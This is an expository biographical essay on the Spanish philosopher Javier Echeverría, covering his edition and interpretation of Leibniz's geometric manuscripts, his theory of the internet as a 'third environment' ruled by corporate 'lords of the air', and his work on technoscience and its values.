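# Javier Echeverría: from Leibniz scholar to philosopher of technoscience

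## Training in mathematics and philosophy, and the Leibniz manuscripts (1948–1995)

Javier Echeverría Ezponda, born in Pamplona in 1948, is a Spanish philosopher and mathematician. His best-known books concern the internet as a social space, the values at work in science and technology, and innovation, but he began by transcribing manuscripts. From 1976 he read, in Hannover, the unpublished geometry of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher who invented calculus independently of Newton. Leibniz hoped to turn much of human reasoning into operations on signs. He also designed a calculating machine and worked out a binary arithmetic. In the *Prólogo* (2023) to his biography of Leibniz, Echeverría calls him a clear precursor of computer science and digital technology for these two achievements. In *El poder del lenguaje científico* (1981), which starts from Leibniz's universal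 system of signs, Echeverría holds that scientific language is an instrument of power, more so than other languages. He returns to the question of who holds power over technical systems in his writing on the internet and artificial intelligence.

Echeverría spent most of his career with three institutions. From 1978 he worked at the San Sebastián campus of the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU), the region's public university in northern Spain. The CSIC is Spain's national research council, and its Instituto de Filosofía is in Madrid. Ikerbasque, the Basque Foundation for Science, funds research professorships in the Basque Country. In *Entrega del Tambor universitario a Javier Echeverria*, a tribute, his UPV/EHU colleague Casado da Rocha (2019) likens him to Leibniz in his taste for languages and his refusal to be confined by any system or dogma.

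### Two doctorates

Echeverría took degrees in philosophy and mathematics at the Complutense University of Madrid, according to Catedral Vitoria's *Javier Echeverría*, a speaker's biography. Herder's *Javier Echeverría*, a publisher's note, dates both degrees to 1970. He received a doctorate in philosophy from Complutense in 1975. Neither biography gives the subject of that thesis, and the publisher's notice for *Leibniz. El archifilósofo* (2023) connects only his second doctorate with Leibniz.

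The second one took him abroad. He writes in the prologue that he worked in Paris in 1975–76 and in Hannover in 1976–78 and again in 1984–85, on grants from the March and Humboldt foundations and the German exchange service DAAD. Albert Heinekamp of the Leibniz-Archiv gave him access to the manuscript folders in 1976. Heinekamp and the French Leibniz scholar Yvon Belaval taught him to transcribe, which he calls a difficult trade.

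He defended the result at the Université Paris I on 21 June 1980 as a *doctorat d'État*, at that time the higher of the French doctorates. Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Catalogue Philosophie (UFR 10)* (2023) lists it in two parts, a study of Leibniz's geometric characteristic in 1679 and a critical edition of the manuscripts concerned. The supervisor was Jean-Toussaint Desanti, a philosopher of mathematics under whom Jacques Derrida had defended his own state doctorate nineteen days earlier. Belaval chaired the jury. (Echeverría's prologue puts the defence in July, but his papers of the 1980s agree with the catalogue.)

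Leibniz's manuscripts need transcribing because he published little and left an enormous mass of papers. The Berlin Academy began its edition of them in 1923 and had filled fifty volumes a century later. Rabouin's *Exploring Leibniz's Nachlass at the Niedersächsische Landesbibliothek in Hanover* reports that more than half of the mathematics remains wholly unpublished, and that the older editions of the rest fall short of modern standards. Echeverría also had little Spanish scholarship to build on. In *Publicaciones sobre G. W. Leibniz en revistas españolas desde 1970 a 1984*, Guillén Vera (1985) surveyed more than 200 Spanish journals and concluded that serious study of Leibniz in Spain was then about twenty years old. His bibliography includes Echeverría's own short introduction, *Leibniz* (1981).

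### A geometry without magnitudes

René Descartes had taught mathematicians to express a figure by an equation between lengths. During his years in Paris (1672–1676), Leibniz came to think this insufficient for two different reasons.

In *La geometría leibniciana*, Echeverría published a draft letter in which Leibniz describes a limit of algebra. Leibniz grants that Viète and Descartes had reduced problems about straight lines to algebra, but denies that anyone could yet write an equation for the area or centre of gravity of a curved figure. For these problems, Leibniz used infinite series of numbers. To find the area of the circle, he cut it into small triangles meeting at a point, where others had used parallel strips. He credited Girard Desargues and Blaise Pascal with the underlying idea that parallel lines are converging lines whose meeting point is infinitely far away. Echeverría sees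 this as already a more general frame of reference than Descartes's axes.

The other complaint, which applies even where an equation is available, is that an equation expresses sizes and gives the position of points only indirectly. In a manuscript of August 1679, Leibniz remarks that it is hard to express by calculation what a figure shows, and harder still to recover the figure from the calculation. Algebra also has to assume the elements of geometry. For example, one needs Pythagoras's theorem to write down the equation of a circle. In September 1679 he told the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens that geometry needed a further analysis that would express *situs*, or situation, as directly as algebra expresses magnitude.

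Analysis situs, the analysis of position and shape apart from size, supplies the project's concepts, and the geometric characteristic (*characteristica geometrica*) is the system of signs that expresses the positions of geometric objects directly. Echeverría gives his fullest account of how the two fit together in *Infini et continu dans les fragments géométriques de Leibniz* (1990), a paper for a Rome conference of November 1986. He quotes a fragment of about 1695 in which Leibniz uses letters for points instead of magnitudes or numbers, and replaces equations with "determinations" and proportion with similarity. In algebra, the proportion a : b = c : d compares four lengths. Leibniz defines similarity without referring to length: two triangles are similar if nobody could tell them apart by examining each on its own, only by perceiving both together.

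Leibniz never published a finished version, so the method is Echeverría's reconstruction, which rests on a general account of analysis that Leibniz gave in a piece on wisdom. In *Infini et continu* it has four steps:

1. Analyse the terms in each proposition of geometry, above all in the axioms, common notions and definitions of Euclid's *Elements*.
2. Replace Euclid's definitions with simpler and better ones, and define the terms that Euclid uses without defining. If a point is "the simplest thing in the extended", one must go on to ask what extension and simplicity require.
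3. Once all the basic notions rest on the new foundation, and only then, introduce signs for them.
4. Prove the known theorems in the new signs, then combine the signs to find new problems, definitions and theorems.

The last step is the test of whether the notation is useful. It must lead to something new, or at least to simpler proofs, rather than merely rewrite Euclid. Leibniz did not get far by that standard.

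He did best with the second step. In 1679, after trying other starting points, he managed to define space, plane, line and point by a single relation, congruence. Two things are congruent if one can take the place of the other without any discernible difference. All points are therefore congruent with each other. For a pair of points, A.B stands for their mutual situation, which Leibniz pictures as a rigid body connecting them, straight or curved. With ≅ for his sign of congruence, A.B ≅ C.D means that one could carry A and B to the places of C and D without altering the body that joins them. Let A, B and C be given points and Y a variable one:

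- Space is the locus of every Y such that Y ≅ A. The condition excludes nothing, since any point is congruent with any other.
- A plane is the locus of every Y such that A.Y ≅ B.Y. These are the points related in the same way to A and to B.
- A straight line is the locus of every Y such that A.Y ≅ B.Y ≅ C.Y, where A, B and C do not themselves lie in a line.
- A point is what is most limited in extension, bare situation. From this Leibniz derives that it has no parts and that all points are congruent, which Euclid takes for granted.

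Echeverría and de Mora (2016), in *Leibniz crítico de Euclides. El método del Analysis Situs*, also quote a passage in which Leibniz uses the formula for the line to define the point, saying that only one Y satisfies it. This is true within a single plane, where Y must be the centre of the circle through A, B and C, but in three dimensions the formula gives a whole line.

The new definitions improve on Euclid's. Euclid says that a straight line "lies evenly" with its points, a phrase Leibniz found obscure. Calling it the line through two points does not help, because any number of bent or curved lines also pass through both. The theorem that two planes intersect in a straight line follows almost immediately from the new definitions. A point on the plane fixed by A and B satisfies A.Y ≅ B.Y, and a point on the plane fixed by B and C satisfies B.Y ≅ C.Y, so a point on both planes satisfies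 the definition of the line. Leibniz sent a summary of this work to Huygens, who took no interest and advised him to spend his time on other research.

Echeverría emphasizes that the connecting body may be curved. In *La geometría leibniciana* he infers from this that Leibniz's geometry depends on no particular way of measuring distance and could be built in a relativistic space in Einstein's sense. The definitions do apply beyond Euclidean geometry, and he cites Georges Lechalas, who noticed that they anticipate those from which Nikolai Lobachevsky reached non-Euclidean geometry. But even without numbers or a ruler, they always presuppose some notion of equal distance, because a rigid body that joins A and B will fit C and D only if the two pairs are equally far apart, whatever its shape. De Risi (2018), in *Analysis Situs, the Foundations of Mathematics, and a Geometry of Space*, accordingly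 treats Euclidean metric relations as the main subject of analysis situs.

### The segment and the angle

The case for a geometry that really does without distance has to rest on other texts, and the best of them concern the continuum. Echeverría's thesis in *Infini et continu* is that Leibniz could analyse continuity with no appeal to number, magnitude or the infinite, and so quite apart from his calculus. One fragment lays down two requirements. The labels are added here for convenience:

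(Contact) Any two parts that together make up the whole have something in common, which is not itself a part.

(Separation) It is also possible to choose two parts, not making up the whole, that have nothing in common, not even a point.

Points C and D lie on a segment AB in the order A, C, D, B. Cutting the segment at C gives two parts, AC and CB, which together make up the segment and share only the point C, which is not a part of the segment. The same is true wherever the segment is cut, so Contact holds. The parts AC and DB share nothing, because CD lies between them, so Separation also holds. Since both conditions hold, the segment is a continuum.

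Next, let EC and ED be two lines drawn from the vertex E inside an angle AEB, so that the order is EA, EC, ED, EB. The parts of an angle are smaller angles. AEC and CEB make up the whole and share the side EC, which is not an angle, so the angle satisfies Contact. But AEC and DEB have the vertex E in common, even though the angle CED lies between them, just as CD lay between the two pieces of the segment. No other choice of parts will help, because every part of the angle has its vertex at E. Separation therefore fails, and the angle is not a continuum. Leibniz adds that the angle is really in the point, or at it, since it stays the same however short its sides are. He compares it to the velocity of a body that is about to leave its place and has not yet moved.

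Echeverría restates this in the language of sets (two parts whose union is the whole and whose intersection is not empty) and calls E a "point of discontinuity". He concludes that Leibniz was close to the modern notions of compactness and, especially, connectedness. This is hard to dispute for Contact. A modern topologist calls a figure connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty closed parts with no point in common, where "closed" means that each part includes its own boundary. Leibniz's segments include their end points, so he is saying much the same thing.

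Separation, however, is not part of the definition of connectedness. The verdict on the angle would puzzle a topologist, because the region between two lines from E is connected, and one can easily cut two pieces out of it that do not touch. Leibniz gets his result because he admits only angles as parts of an angle. He has found a difference between two kinds of geometric object, and "point of discontinuity" is Echeverría's interpretation of it.

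### How modern is this Leibniz?

Two further groups of texts support the topological reading. In 1679 Leibniz argues that a thing can move to the place of a congruent thing, keeping its form, only by passing through others congruent with both. Since all points are congruent, a line can run from any point to any other, through any number of given points. He says much the same in 1714. Topologists call a space arc-connected when a path within it joins any two of its points. Echeverría used these passages in his state thesis to present Leibniz as a forerunner of topology, and he and de Mora now find an early form of the idea in a dissertation of 1666. The idea is of interest because geometers constantly relied on it without stating it.

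The remaining evidence is a 1691 fragment on continuous change. Leibniz writes that a figure can change into a similar one by passing only through similar figures, each differing less from the two extremes than they differ from each other, and that only one such change is uniform. A circle has a determinate change into a given ellipse because corresponding elements change into corresponding elements. Echeverría interprets this as a one-to-one correspondence and speaks of "homeomorphism", the relation between figures that can be continuously and reversibly transformed into each other. Leibniz's example of a failure counts somewhat against this reading, because it shows him still classifying figures by shape. He finds no determinate change between a square and a concentric circle, which topology treats as the same figure.

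Echeverría knew that all this could be called anachronistic. In *La geometría leibniciana* he mentions the dispute over whether Leibniz was a precursor of topology, citing the mathematician Hans Freudenthal, and sides with those who say he was. In his view, Leibniz anticipated many ideas of twentieth-century geometry but did not influence its development. He is more guarded in the Rome paper, where he warns against looking to Leibniz for a precursor of the present topological definition of the continuum, and against taking any single draft as Leibniz's true doctrine. He now sees a deeper link with topology, in method and language. But he did not give up the broader claim. He opens the same paper by stating that these researches pushed Leibniz towards modern topology, and thirty years later he and de Mora were still calling some of the manuscripts topological.

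The later standard work, De Risi (2007), *Geometry and Monadology*, rates the mathematics less highly. It is the first comprehensive history of Leibniz's geometry, and it treats the geometry mainly as a way into his philosophy of space. De Risi finds hardly any result in these studies that the Greeks did not already know. De Risi (2016), in *Reception and legacy*, judges their influence on later geometry almost non-existent, since Leibniz published none of them. Echeverría does not really disagree. He had conceded in Rome that the results were far slighter than those of the calculus, and he and de Mora call De Risi's book excellent and its argument about space convincing. They add that it fits the late writings best, whereas in the 1670s and early 1680s Leibniz was chiefly occupied with correcting Euclid.

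### The 1995 edition

Echeverría edited the manuscripts from that earlier period. His critical edition of the 1679 manuscripts, the second volume of his thesis, circulated on microfilm from 1984. Vrin published the book in Paris in 1995 as Leibniz's *La caractéristique géométrique*, with the Latin and a French translation on facing pages, in 367 pages. Echeverría established the text and wrote an introduction and notes. Marc Parmentier translated it and added notes and a postface.

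Carl Immanuel Gerhardt's nineteenth-century edition had already printed the volume's main text, dated 10 August 1679. Echeverría added the surrounding texts, which matter a great deal because Leibniz worked by trial definitions. The volume runs from a first essay of 1677 to drafts of 1680. The August manuscript takes up about eighty pages, counting both the Latin and the French, and the summary for Huygens takes up nine, so a reader can see how little of the reasoning Huygens was shown. The drafts also show Leibniz changing his mind. A few months after using the congruence of points to define the straight line, he tried in January 1680 to define it by the similarity of part and whole. This change supports Echeverría's warning against taking one draft for the doctrine.

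Duchesneau (1997), who had defended his own state doctorate under Desanti four months after Echeverría, reviewed *La caractéristique géométrique* in the Canadian journal *Dialogue*. A later study of the failed exchange with Huygens, *Por qué Huygens no entendió el "analysis situs" de Leibniz*, cites Echeverría's introduction. Scholars who agree with De Risi that analysis situs is about distance need the edition's 1679 drafts as much as those who favor the topological reading.

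Its scope is limited. Echeverría published a further manuscript, *Circa Geometrica Generalia* (1991), in the journal *Theoria*, and transcribed others on perspective. In 2016 Echeverría and de Mora listed three more from the early 1680s that had not yet been edited. One of them, the *Specimen Analyseos Figuratae* of about 1683, perhaps deserves to be called "topological" more than any other. In it, Leibniz defines the points inside and outside a circle, and states as an axiom that a continuum lying partly within a figure and partly outside it must meet the boundary.

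## The Basque university and the theory of the third environment (1978–2000)

Echeverría began work in San Sebastián in 1978, two years before he completed his Paris doctorate. Casado da Rocha points out that the University of the Basque Country did not yet exist as such. Echeverría helped found its centre at Zorroaga and became the centre's dean. The centre grew into two present-day faculties, one of psychology and one of education, philosophy and anthropology. He also helped start the summer courses and held the chair of logic and philosophy of science. He served as both dean and vice-rector before joining the CSIC in 1996. Casado da Rocha, a sympathetic source speaking at a prize-giving, grants that a mythology has grown up around Zorroaga but maintains that it was a radical innovation.

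His first book, *Sobre el juego*, was about games. He returned to the subject in 1999, when he counted video games among the technologies creating a new social space. By then he had published three books on that space and, in 1995, one on the philosophy of science.

### From the city at a distance to the third environment

The earliest of the three, *Telépolis* (1994), describes a city whose inhabitants deal with each other at a distance. Television is its public square, the networks are its streets, and whole countries are its neighbourhoods. The main argument is economic. A family watching television believes it is resting, but it is also helping to produce a commodity, the seconds of viewing that the channel sells to advertisers. Echeverría calls this commodity the "telesecond" and concludes that Telépolis turns leisure into work. The argument applies at least as well to a website funded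 by advertising as to a television channel.

He judged the new city by a single standard, that one way of organising social life is better than another if it can integrate more differences. An early reviewer thought this principle owed something to Leibniz, but complained that Echeverría had not explained what "integrate" meant, and that a worldwide network might just as easily make all cultures alike. The reviewer also objected that Echeverría described the social effects of the technologies without asking what the technologies were.

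*Cosmopolitas domésticos* (1995) applies the argument to the home. Echeverría summarised it in *Tecnology and domestic cosmopolitanism*, a talk he gave in Barcelona in June 1995. He argued that running water, gas and electric light had made houses more comfortable without changing daily life very deeply. The telephone, television, computer and bank card do change it, in his view, because they work as doors and windows onto places thousands of kilometres away. Immanuel Kant had expected a cosmopolitan order to come about through states, but Echeverría saw one arising in living rooms, where children in particular met far more cultures than their grandparents had. He also forecast that homes would tend to become the place of work and cities the place of rest. Remote work has since spread, but this exchange of roles is far from complete.

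This book won the Anagrama essay prize in 1995. One biographical account names *Telépolis* as the winner, but a different publisher, Destino, had published it the year before.

In *21 tesis sobre el Tercer Entorno, Telépolis y la vida cotidiana*, a paper for a 1997 congress that was published in 1998, Echeverría distinguished the third environment, the space that electronic technologies open up, from Telépolis, the city that people might build there. He had previously treated the two together. The distinction matters for his politics because the space can fill with activity without ever becoming a city. *Los señores del aire* (1999) is based on this distinction. Its three parts analyse the space, what people do in it, and who rules it and how they might turn it into a city. The book won Spain's National Essay Prize in 2000.

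### What the three environments are

The human body adapted to the natural environment (E1), whose social forms include the clan, the hut and spoken language. People act there within the range of their senses, from a few centimetres for touch to a few kilometres for sight and hearing. The urban environment (E2) consists of towns and cities, with their writing, schools, factories and states. In the third environment (E3), people act at a distance through electronic networks. It lies on top of the other two without replacing them. Echeverría says in the theses that nobody can live in Telépolis, so people will go on living in the buildings of the older environments.

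Echeverría's third environment depends on seven technologies. *Periodismo electrónico y señores del aire*, his inaugural lecture to journalists for the academic year 1999–2000, lists them as the telephone, television, electronic money, computer networks such as the internet, multimedia, video games and virtual reality. Four years earlier he had named only the first four. Rius Oliva's study guide *Los señores del aire*, which shares its title with Echeverría's book, lists radio and hypertext instead of video games and virtual reality. The exact list matters little, and Echeverría expected it to grow.

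Echeverría calls the third environment a space, and not just a new medium of communication, because people can act in it. Someone who releases a computer virus can destroy files without telling anyone anything. Currency traders can ruin a country from their screens. In 1996 a missile killed the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev by following the signal from his telephone during a call. If the networks were only a medium, the main political question about them would be freedom of expression. But Echeverría infers that they also need rules for action, since every city limits what its inhabitants may do much more strictly than what they may say.

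### The twenty differences

Echeverría characterises the third environment by twenty contrasts with the other two, which for this purpose he treats as one. In Rius Oliva's guide they fall into four groups:

| Group | Natural and urban environments → third environment |
|---|---|
| Mathematical | near → distant; enclosure → network |
| Physical | presence → representation; matter → information; natural → artificial; synchronous → multichronic; extension → compression; bodily movement → electronic flow; slow → fast; settled on land → settled in the air; stable → unstable; local → global |
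| Epistemic | five senses → two senses; internal natural memory → external artificial memory; analogue → digital; separate sign systems → integrated sign systems |
| Social | homogeneous → heterogeneous; national → transnational; self-sufficiency → interdependence; production → consumption |

These are all matters of degree, and several overlap. A printed book, for example, already puts the reader in touch with someone far away and perhaps long dead. Echeverría claims that features that were exceptional in the city are normal in the third environment.

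**Near or distant, enclosure or network.** To pick fruit, drive a car or kiss someone, one has to be close to the thing or the person. In the third environment, distance makes no difference to whether an action is possible. The other mathematical contrast, between enclosure and network, concerns the shape of the places where people act. A room, a house and a walled town each have an inside, a boundary and an outside, and people who want to do something together usually go through a door and meet inside. On a network they need a connection to some node, wherever their bodies are. Networks still have boundaries, but these don't have to enclose a physical area. Echeverría compares passwords to locks and wants every person to have a private "telehouse".

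This is the vocabulary of his work on Leibniz, and the book makes the connection when it discusses the physical contrast between extension and compression. Descartes had treated space as extension in three dimensions. According to Rius Oliva, Leibniz's analysis of situation reworked this idea and so made possible topology and graph theory, the mathematics of points and the links between them. The guide's example is an underground map, which shows the stations and their connections but ignores the distances.

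The link to Leibniz is real but looser than it appears. The phrase "made possible" is stronger than anything Echeverría claimed as a Leibniz scholar. The underground map has little in common with Leibniz's definitions of 1679, which depend on equal distances, because two stations can be any distance apart without altering the map. Leibniz's fragments on contact and separation are a closer precedent. Echeverría does not mention Leibniz in the theses of 1997, where he contrasts the topology of enclosures with that of networks.

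In a city people act in person, whereas in the third environment they act through representations made beforehand, such as a nickname or an image. Rius Oliva therefore hopes that sex discrimination might lessen where bodies are absent, as in remote work. That seems optimistic, since a representation can still reveal a person's sex through a name, voice or photograph.

Echeverría called the third environment "multichronic", in contrast to synchronous settings such as a conversation in a room, where everybody has to be there at once. An email can wait for days, and a computer virus can repeat its action long after its author has logged off. He chose the word "multichronic" because the third environment also includes exchanges in real time, such as telephone calls. Here he disagrees with the sociologist Manuel Castells, whose "space of flows" depends on practices that share the same time. Echeverría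 does not consider simultaneity a condition of social space.

Two neighbours who telephone each other send their words through a large technical system instead of crossing the landing. Echeverría places the foundations of that system literally in the air, in communications satellites, and this image gives his 1999 book its title. One reviewer of the book found this confusing and proposed contrasting physical with technological foundations. The reviewer was right, because geostationary satellites orbit far above the atmosphere, and Rius Oliva's own description includes cables under the sea and beneath the streets.

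**Senses and memory.** The third environment reaches only sight and hearing, which is why Echeverría attached such importance to research on transmitting touch. It also affects memory. Someone who files a letter in a drawer no longer has to remember what it says, but still has to remember which drawer it is in. Rius Oliva calls this knowledge of where things are "metamemory". On a network, file names and indexes store this knowledge too. Networks also record dealings that once left no trace, as Echeverría told Barcelona's journalists in the mid-1990s.

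**Self-sufficiency or interdependence.** Of the twenty contrasts, this one matters most to Echeverría's politics. The modern citizen's ideal is to think independently, earn a living and rely on nobody. In the third environment, even the simplest act relies on equipment that users could not build, often do not understand, and need other people to keep running.

Rius Oliva uses a school to show how the contrasts combine. In the city, a school is near, enclosed, attended in person, synchronous, analogue and monolingual. He also calls it "transnational", apparently a slip for "national". Pupils go to one building at a set hour, and a teacher speaks to them in one language. A school in the third environment is distant, networked, representational, asynchronous, digital, multilingual and transnational. Pupils connect from anywhere, at any hour, to material that may come from another country.

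The example also shows that an activity can have some of the properties without the others. A lesson over live video is distant and networked, but it is synchronous and may well be monolingual and national. The twenty contrasts therefore work better as a checklist for describing an institution than as a test of whether it belongs to the third environment. With them, Echeverría partly met the earlier complaint about *Telépolis*, because he now described the structure of the space as well as its effects. He still said more about what the technologies make possible than about how they work.

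### Lords and vassals

Between 1995 and 1999 Echeverría became more pessimistic. He still wanted Telépolis built, but he told journalists that there had been a clear regression, because the large companies regarded the new space as a market to conquer. He calls these companies the lords of the air (*señores del aire*). They are the transnational electricity, telephone, television, computing and media firms that build, maintain and renew the third environment. They fight each other for control of the networks, the information that passes through them, and the users, who are valuable as customers and as a source of further information.

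*Democratizar la sociedad de la información* (2000), a lecture Echeverría gave in San Sebastián that December, explains why states do not rule the third environment. He argues that democracy depends on three principles that come before any election: civil power stands above other powers; the executive, legislature and courts are separate; and all three are organised by territory. In his view, the third environment meets none of them. It has no civil power, governments that want order on the internet think of cyberpolice but never of judges or legislators, and networks cross borders. After the "I love you" virus of 2000, he asked whether the crime had taken place in the Philippines, where the virus came from, or in the places where it destroyed files, and whose law applied.

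The companies fill the gap. They set the rules, and they treat the people who connect as clients, not as citizens. They even issue identities. A state gives each citizen one legal name and address. In the third environment a person has a telephone number, a card number, passwords and an email address, nearly all of which come from companies, and each company keeps its own list of customers secret from its rivals. If another firm buys the provider, the customer's address may change without anyone having asked. Since users can do nothing there without the companies' services, Echeverría calls them "tele-vassals" or "tele-serfs", and the whole arrangement neo-feudal. (In 2026 he was still speaking of "technoserfs".)

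Echeverría knew that the many self-governing communities on the internet of the 1990s were an obvious counterexample. The activist John Perry Barlow had declared cyberspace independent of states in 1996. Echeverría compares such communities to territories with a special charter, which are free but remain part of the feudal order. Most are eventually taken over by a lord or become lords themselves.

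The reviewer who disliked the "air" also wondered why this should count as feudalism and not simply as capitalism with very large firms. The best answer, which the reviewer worked out from the book, is that the companies' power is closer to a feudal lord's than to a capitalist's. A capitalist owns the means of production, while a feudal lord owns the land, which people need in order to do anything. The companies likewise own the space itself, which people need for everything they do in it.

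This justifies half of the feudal metaphor. Dependence on whoever owns the ground is feudal, and Echeverría describes it accurately. But serfs could not leave, whereas Echeverría himself says the companies compete fiercely for users, which would be pointless if users could not move. He also concedes that the companies are not lords with the power of life and death. How feudal the third environment is therefore depends on how hard it is to change provider and whether the next provider offers different terms, and he measures neither.

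He was unusually willing to be wrong. In the lecture to journalists, he made more than two dozen forecasts that readers can now check, and he ended by saying that the hypothesis of the third environment might be false, or at least inexact. He expected that whoever controlled private distribution networks would have more power over the press than the big media groups then had, and newspapers' later dependence on search engines and social networks bears him out. He also expected states to have little control over electronic journalism, but he underestimated them, as national firewalls show.

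### Civil institutions for Telépolis

Echeverría's remedy is to civilise, democratise and humanise the third environment. Civilising it means giving it public spaces and public authorities, as well as private and intimate spaces that others must respect. In the theses of 1997 he had already proposed some basic rights. Access should be free and voluntary for every human being. Everyone should be entitled to a telehouse and should own the representations they generate. Nobody should have to send or receive anything without consenting.

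Democracy is harder to arrange, and electronic voting does not solve the problem. Ordinary constituencies are nested, town within province within country, and each voter has one legal address. Networks overlap. The same person may belong to five of them, and to one under two names, so there is no definite unit to count for "one person, one vote". Echeverría therefore suggests starting from activities. People who work, trade or do research on the networks would set up a civil power for their own sector, as trade unions and scientific societies once did, and the sectors would later federate. He also imagines elected representatives who could supervise the companies and act as a counterweight to them, like a House of Commons facing the Lords, but would not take the decisions. All this would require a new "infosocial" contract that the companies would also have to join.

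The proposal is weakest in explaining why the companies would sign, and Echeverría admits that it is to some extent utopian. He hopes for pressure from users, help from existing institutions, and perhaps an unusually enlightened lord. He doubts that states can do much, because the companies increasingly influence elections. Territorial law has since proved stronger than he expected. The European Union is the kind of territorial power he thought ill-suited to the task, yet its data protection rules, which have applied since 2018, bind foreign companies that offer services to people in the Union.

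Other critics questioned the image of the city itself, because cities have many problems and a new space might deserve a less familiar model. Echeverría shared the doubt in *Teleopolis and dreamt cities*, a lecture on the future of Bilbao, where he says it is unclear whether the concept of a city can accommodate a society whose members are far apart and share no territory. He keeps the concept by defining a city as a place and time in which many different human activities can go on, and he points out that Plato and Aristotle theorised the *polis* without discussing its buildings. This definition answers the charge that he was copying the old city's layout, but it shows only that a city is a possible model, not that it is the best one.

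He worked out the practical side most fully for education, in *Quince propuestas para una política educativa en el tercer entorno*, a sequel to the closing chapters of the 1999 book. Three of the fifteen proposals give the flavour:

- Educational networks should reach homes as well as schools, and parents need training along with teachers. Equipment is of little use if nobody knows how to teach with it.
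- Existing classrooms should stay. By way of illustration, Echeverría would give each of the three environments a third of school time, so that children also learn to act in nature and in the city.
- The networks should count as public spaces even when a private body runs them, with strong confidentiality and no interference from other networks.

The last of these applies his politics on a small scale. Building and maintaining the classroom does not make a company lord of the pupils. Echeverría thought the matter urgent because he expected the inability to act in the third environment to be a worse handicap than illiteracy had been in the city. For the same reason, he wanted young children to learn mainly by doing things there, and he thought the online playground mattered as much as the lessons.

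## Technoscience and its values at the CSIC (1995–2007)

Echeverría moved from San Sebastián to Madrid in stages. He spent the academic years 1992–93 and 1993–94 as a researcher at the CSIC's Instituto de Filosofía while still holding his Basque chair. According to Herder, he was the institute's research professor of science, technology and society from 1996. He also became its director. According to another Herder publisher's note, *Reyes Mate*, the philosopher Reyes Mate directed the institute from 1990 to 1998. José María González succeeded him, followed by Echeverría and then Concha Roldán, so Echeverría's term began some time after 1998.

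By 1995 he was president of Spain's Society of Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science, an office he still held in 1997. He was also vice-president of the Spanish Society of the History of Science and sat on the board of the Spanish Foundation for Science and Technology. He belonged to the International Academy of the Philosophy of Science in Brussels, as did the logician and animal-rights campaigner Jesús Mosterín, his colleague at the institute. Echeverría wrote Mosterín's obituary, *Jesús Mosterín in memoriam*, in 2017.

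### Four contexts instead of two

In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which a scientist comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which scientists show that the idea is sound. He assigned discovery to psychologists and justification to philosophers. August Kekulé, for example, reportedly thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. On Reichenbach's view, the dream is a matter for biographers, and the philosopher asks only whether the evidence supports the ring structure.

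Echeverría rejects this pair in *Filosofía de la Ciencia* (1995), much of which he worked out during his two years as a guest in Madrid. He distinguishes four contexts:

- Education covers the teaching of science and also its diffusion among the public, for example through museums and popular magazines.
- Innovation puts scientific discoveries together with new technologies.
- Evaluation widens Reichenbach's justification. People test theories against evidence, but they also judge research projects, instruments and applications.
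- Application is where science runs into problems that do not come up in basic research.

Echeverría makes his case for education most fully in *Enseñanza de la ciencia y educación en valores* (2001). He argues that people must learn a good deal of science, including skills such as measuring and experimenting, before they can discover, justify or apply anything in it. Students also absorb a particular way of doing science. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had remarked that the context of pedagogy differs from the context of justification almost as much as from the context of discovery. Philosophers passed over this remark, but Echeverría takes it up. He adds that scientific communities compete to have their own people in teaching posts, and that syllabuses change much more slowly than research does. Someone who studies only research will therefore miss how changes in science lead to changes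 in society.

A follower of Reichenbach could accept all of this and correctly reply that it has no bearing on whether a theory is true, but Echeverría's point is about what philosophers of science should study. He thinks they should study science as people actually practise it, and he calls a theory of knowledge without a theory of practice one-eyed. He also does not want to replace justification with discovery and let sociology explain the rest.

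The 1995 book discusses evaluation separately in teaching, in innovation and in application, so evaluation is both one of the four contexts and part of the other three. The contexts seem best understood as overlapping kinds of activity, not as stages through which an idea passes. On this reading, evaluation has a special position among them. Most of Echeverría's later work on science is about evaluation.

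### What changed in the technoscientific revolution

*La revolución tecnocientífica* (2003) argues that science changed radically in the second half of the twentieth century, more in how people organise and carry out research than in their theories. The undated course notes *tema 5 ciencias macrociencia y tecnociencia* quote him as saying that researchers now have to produce technological developments that lead to innovations companies or society take up, and that scientists in 1904 had nothing of the kind in mind.

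Echeverría dates the beginning of technoscience to the Second World War. In *De la filosofía de la ciencia a la filosofía de la innovación*, he traces the change discipline by discipline. Physics changed first, with the wartime Radiation Laboratories and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Mathematics changed with ENIAC, an early electronic computer built for the American army. Medicine followed with the National Institutes of Health and the large drug companies, astronomy with Sputnik and NASA, and biology with genetic engineering and the Human Genome Project.

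The 2003 book divides the same history largely by who paid for the research. Governments, especially the military, funded the big science of the 1940s and 1950s. After a period of stagnation that began in the later 1960s, private companies in the United States started, around 1980, to fund a growing share of research, from which they expected patents and profits. Echeverría reserves "technoscience" in the strict sense for this last phase, although in the later article he applies the prefix "techno-" to the wartime projects too. The sequencing of the human genome involved both models. A publicly funded consortium and a private company, Celera, raced each other and announced their drafts together in 2000.

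This revolution differs in kind from those Kuhn described. In his account, results that a theory cannot explain accumulate until specialists lose confidence in it and adopt a new, partly incompatible theory, as when Einstein's physics replaced Newton's. The Manhattan Project was new in its scale, secrecy, military command and dependence on industry, but it replaced no theory, and its physicists relied on what they already understood about nuclear fission. Technoscience also coexists with older ways of working, whereas a new paradigm replaces the old one.

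The crises differ as well. *Javier Echeverría's Perspective*, a review by the Argentine philosopher of science Ambrosini (2023), describes Echeverría's idea of "axiological crises", from axiology, the study of values. Scientists in such a crisis doubt whether their work benefits people, the environment or the society they live in, even though they have no doubts about their theories. The physicists who petitioned President Truman in July 1945 to restrain the use of the atomic bomb are an example, since none of them doubted that it would work. According to Ambrosini, Echeverría calls it an "ostrich policy" when scientists treat such questions as none of their business.

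To distinguish technoscience from techniques and technologies, Echeverría starts with a distinction between the latter two that he shares with Miguel Ángel Quintanilla, a Spanish philosopher of technology. Every human culture has techniques, such as pottery. Technologies draw on scientific knowledge, and industry develops them. Echeverría adds that in technoscience the research also cannot go on without technology, just as biologists cannot sequence a genome without computers.

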